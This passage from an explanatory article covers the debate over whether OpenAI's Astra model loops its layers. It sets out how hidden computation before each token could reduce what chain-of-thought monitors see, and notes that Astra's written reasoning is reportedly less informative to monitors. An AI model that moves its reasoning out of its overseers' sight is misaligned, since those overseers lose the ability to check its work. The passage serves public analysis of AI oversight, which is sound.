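Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. In the same public reply, he said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but he neither confirmed nor denied looping. His statement is also consistent with a model that has additional ordinary layers instead of looping. On 9 September, Raschka still described the report as unconfirmed, though he thought it highly likely that Astra uses some looping.

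Jeremy Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (2026), in Fortune, goes further and presents looping in part of the model as a fact. It also reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping. That statement would confirm some looping, but none of Kahn's quotes from Pachocki do.

A looped transformer can write a chain of thought one token at a time like any other model, as Raschka points out about Geiping and colleagues' version. Kahn also writes that a looped transformer's only output in natural language is its final answer, but that would be true of a latent reasoning model that did all its reasoning in vectors. Astra does write a chain of thought, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a system that monitors it. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor,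 GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not attribute the change to looping.

### Extra layers or an adjustable dial

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, warned that the change could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Tech Brew's *Astra’s black box problem*. He welcomed Pachocki's figure but pointed out that it would also hold if the number of loops were adjustable and OpenAI had set it low for now. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, didn't know whether Astra itself was much harder to monitor but feared that OpenAI could greatly increase the looping later, according to it-daily's *New Reasoning Technique in OpenAI’s Astra Model Alarms AI Safety Experts*.

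Raschka replied that looping adds computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do, and does not hide a chain of thought. A 22-layer model run twice does about as much hidden computation as a 44-layer model, and few people object to a model for having 44 layers. A looped model might write fewer steps, but so might any more capable model. At similar performance, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna writes about 80 per cent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Raschka doubts that writing fewer tokens makes Sol much less interpretable.

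*The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay from the same month, illustrates his point with a four-layer model that goes through layers 2 and 3 three times:

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

The result has a depth of eight, the same as an ordinary eight-layer model. It is probably less capable, because the repeated layers add no new weights to store knowledge in.

Raschka's argument is convincing for a given depth, and *How concerned should we be* also accepts it. But it doesn't address Greenblatt's concern about how easily the depth could increase. An ordinary model's depth is fixed before training, and extra layers make training slower and more expensive. A looped model, however, could be trained with few loops and run with more. Geiping and colleagues' model rarely ran 64 loops in training but could make use of that many afterwards.

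How serious this is depends on whether many loops are worthwhile. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass helped little and made training slower and less stable. *How concerned should we be* lists other recent models that use only two or four loops, including the largest, with 20 billion parameters. However, its author had an AI model summarise this literature and had not read most of the papers. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the pattern holds for much larger models.

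Kahn cites savings of 50 to 90 per cent in computing power for looped models with the same performance as ordinary ones. Raschka describes a more careful comparison called SMELT, which matched looped and ordinary models on size, cache and computation per token. Running half of the layers twice saved about 7 to 18 per cent of the training computation. That is a reason to use a second pass, but it is weak evidence about whether a company would want dozens.

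Even a factor of two may matter more than it seems. *How concerned should we be* cites an estimate, based on open models, that models with 1.3 times as many layers can do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. The researchers who made the estimate have little confidence in the exact number, and a repeated layer probably helps less than a new one. The article also quotes Geoffrey Irving, who was told by specialists in circuit complexity that a limit on depth guarantees little unless it is very low. For example, ten rounds of combining swaps are enough to track the ball under the cups through 1,000 swaps.

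Knowing Astra's depth therefore isn't enough to determine how much it can work out before it writes. Greenblatt asked OpenAI for more direct evidence, including evidence on whether Astra's abilities within a single forward pass improved more than the trend in earlier models would predict.
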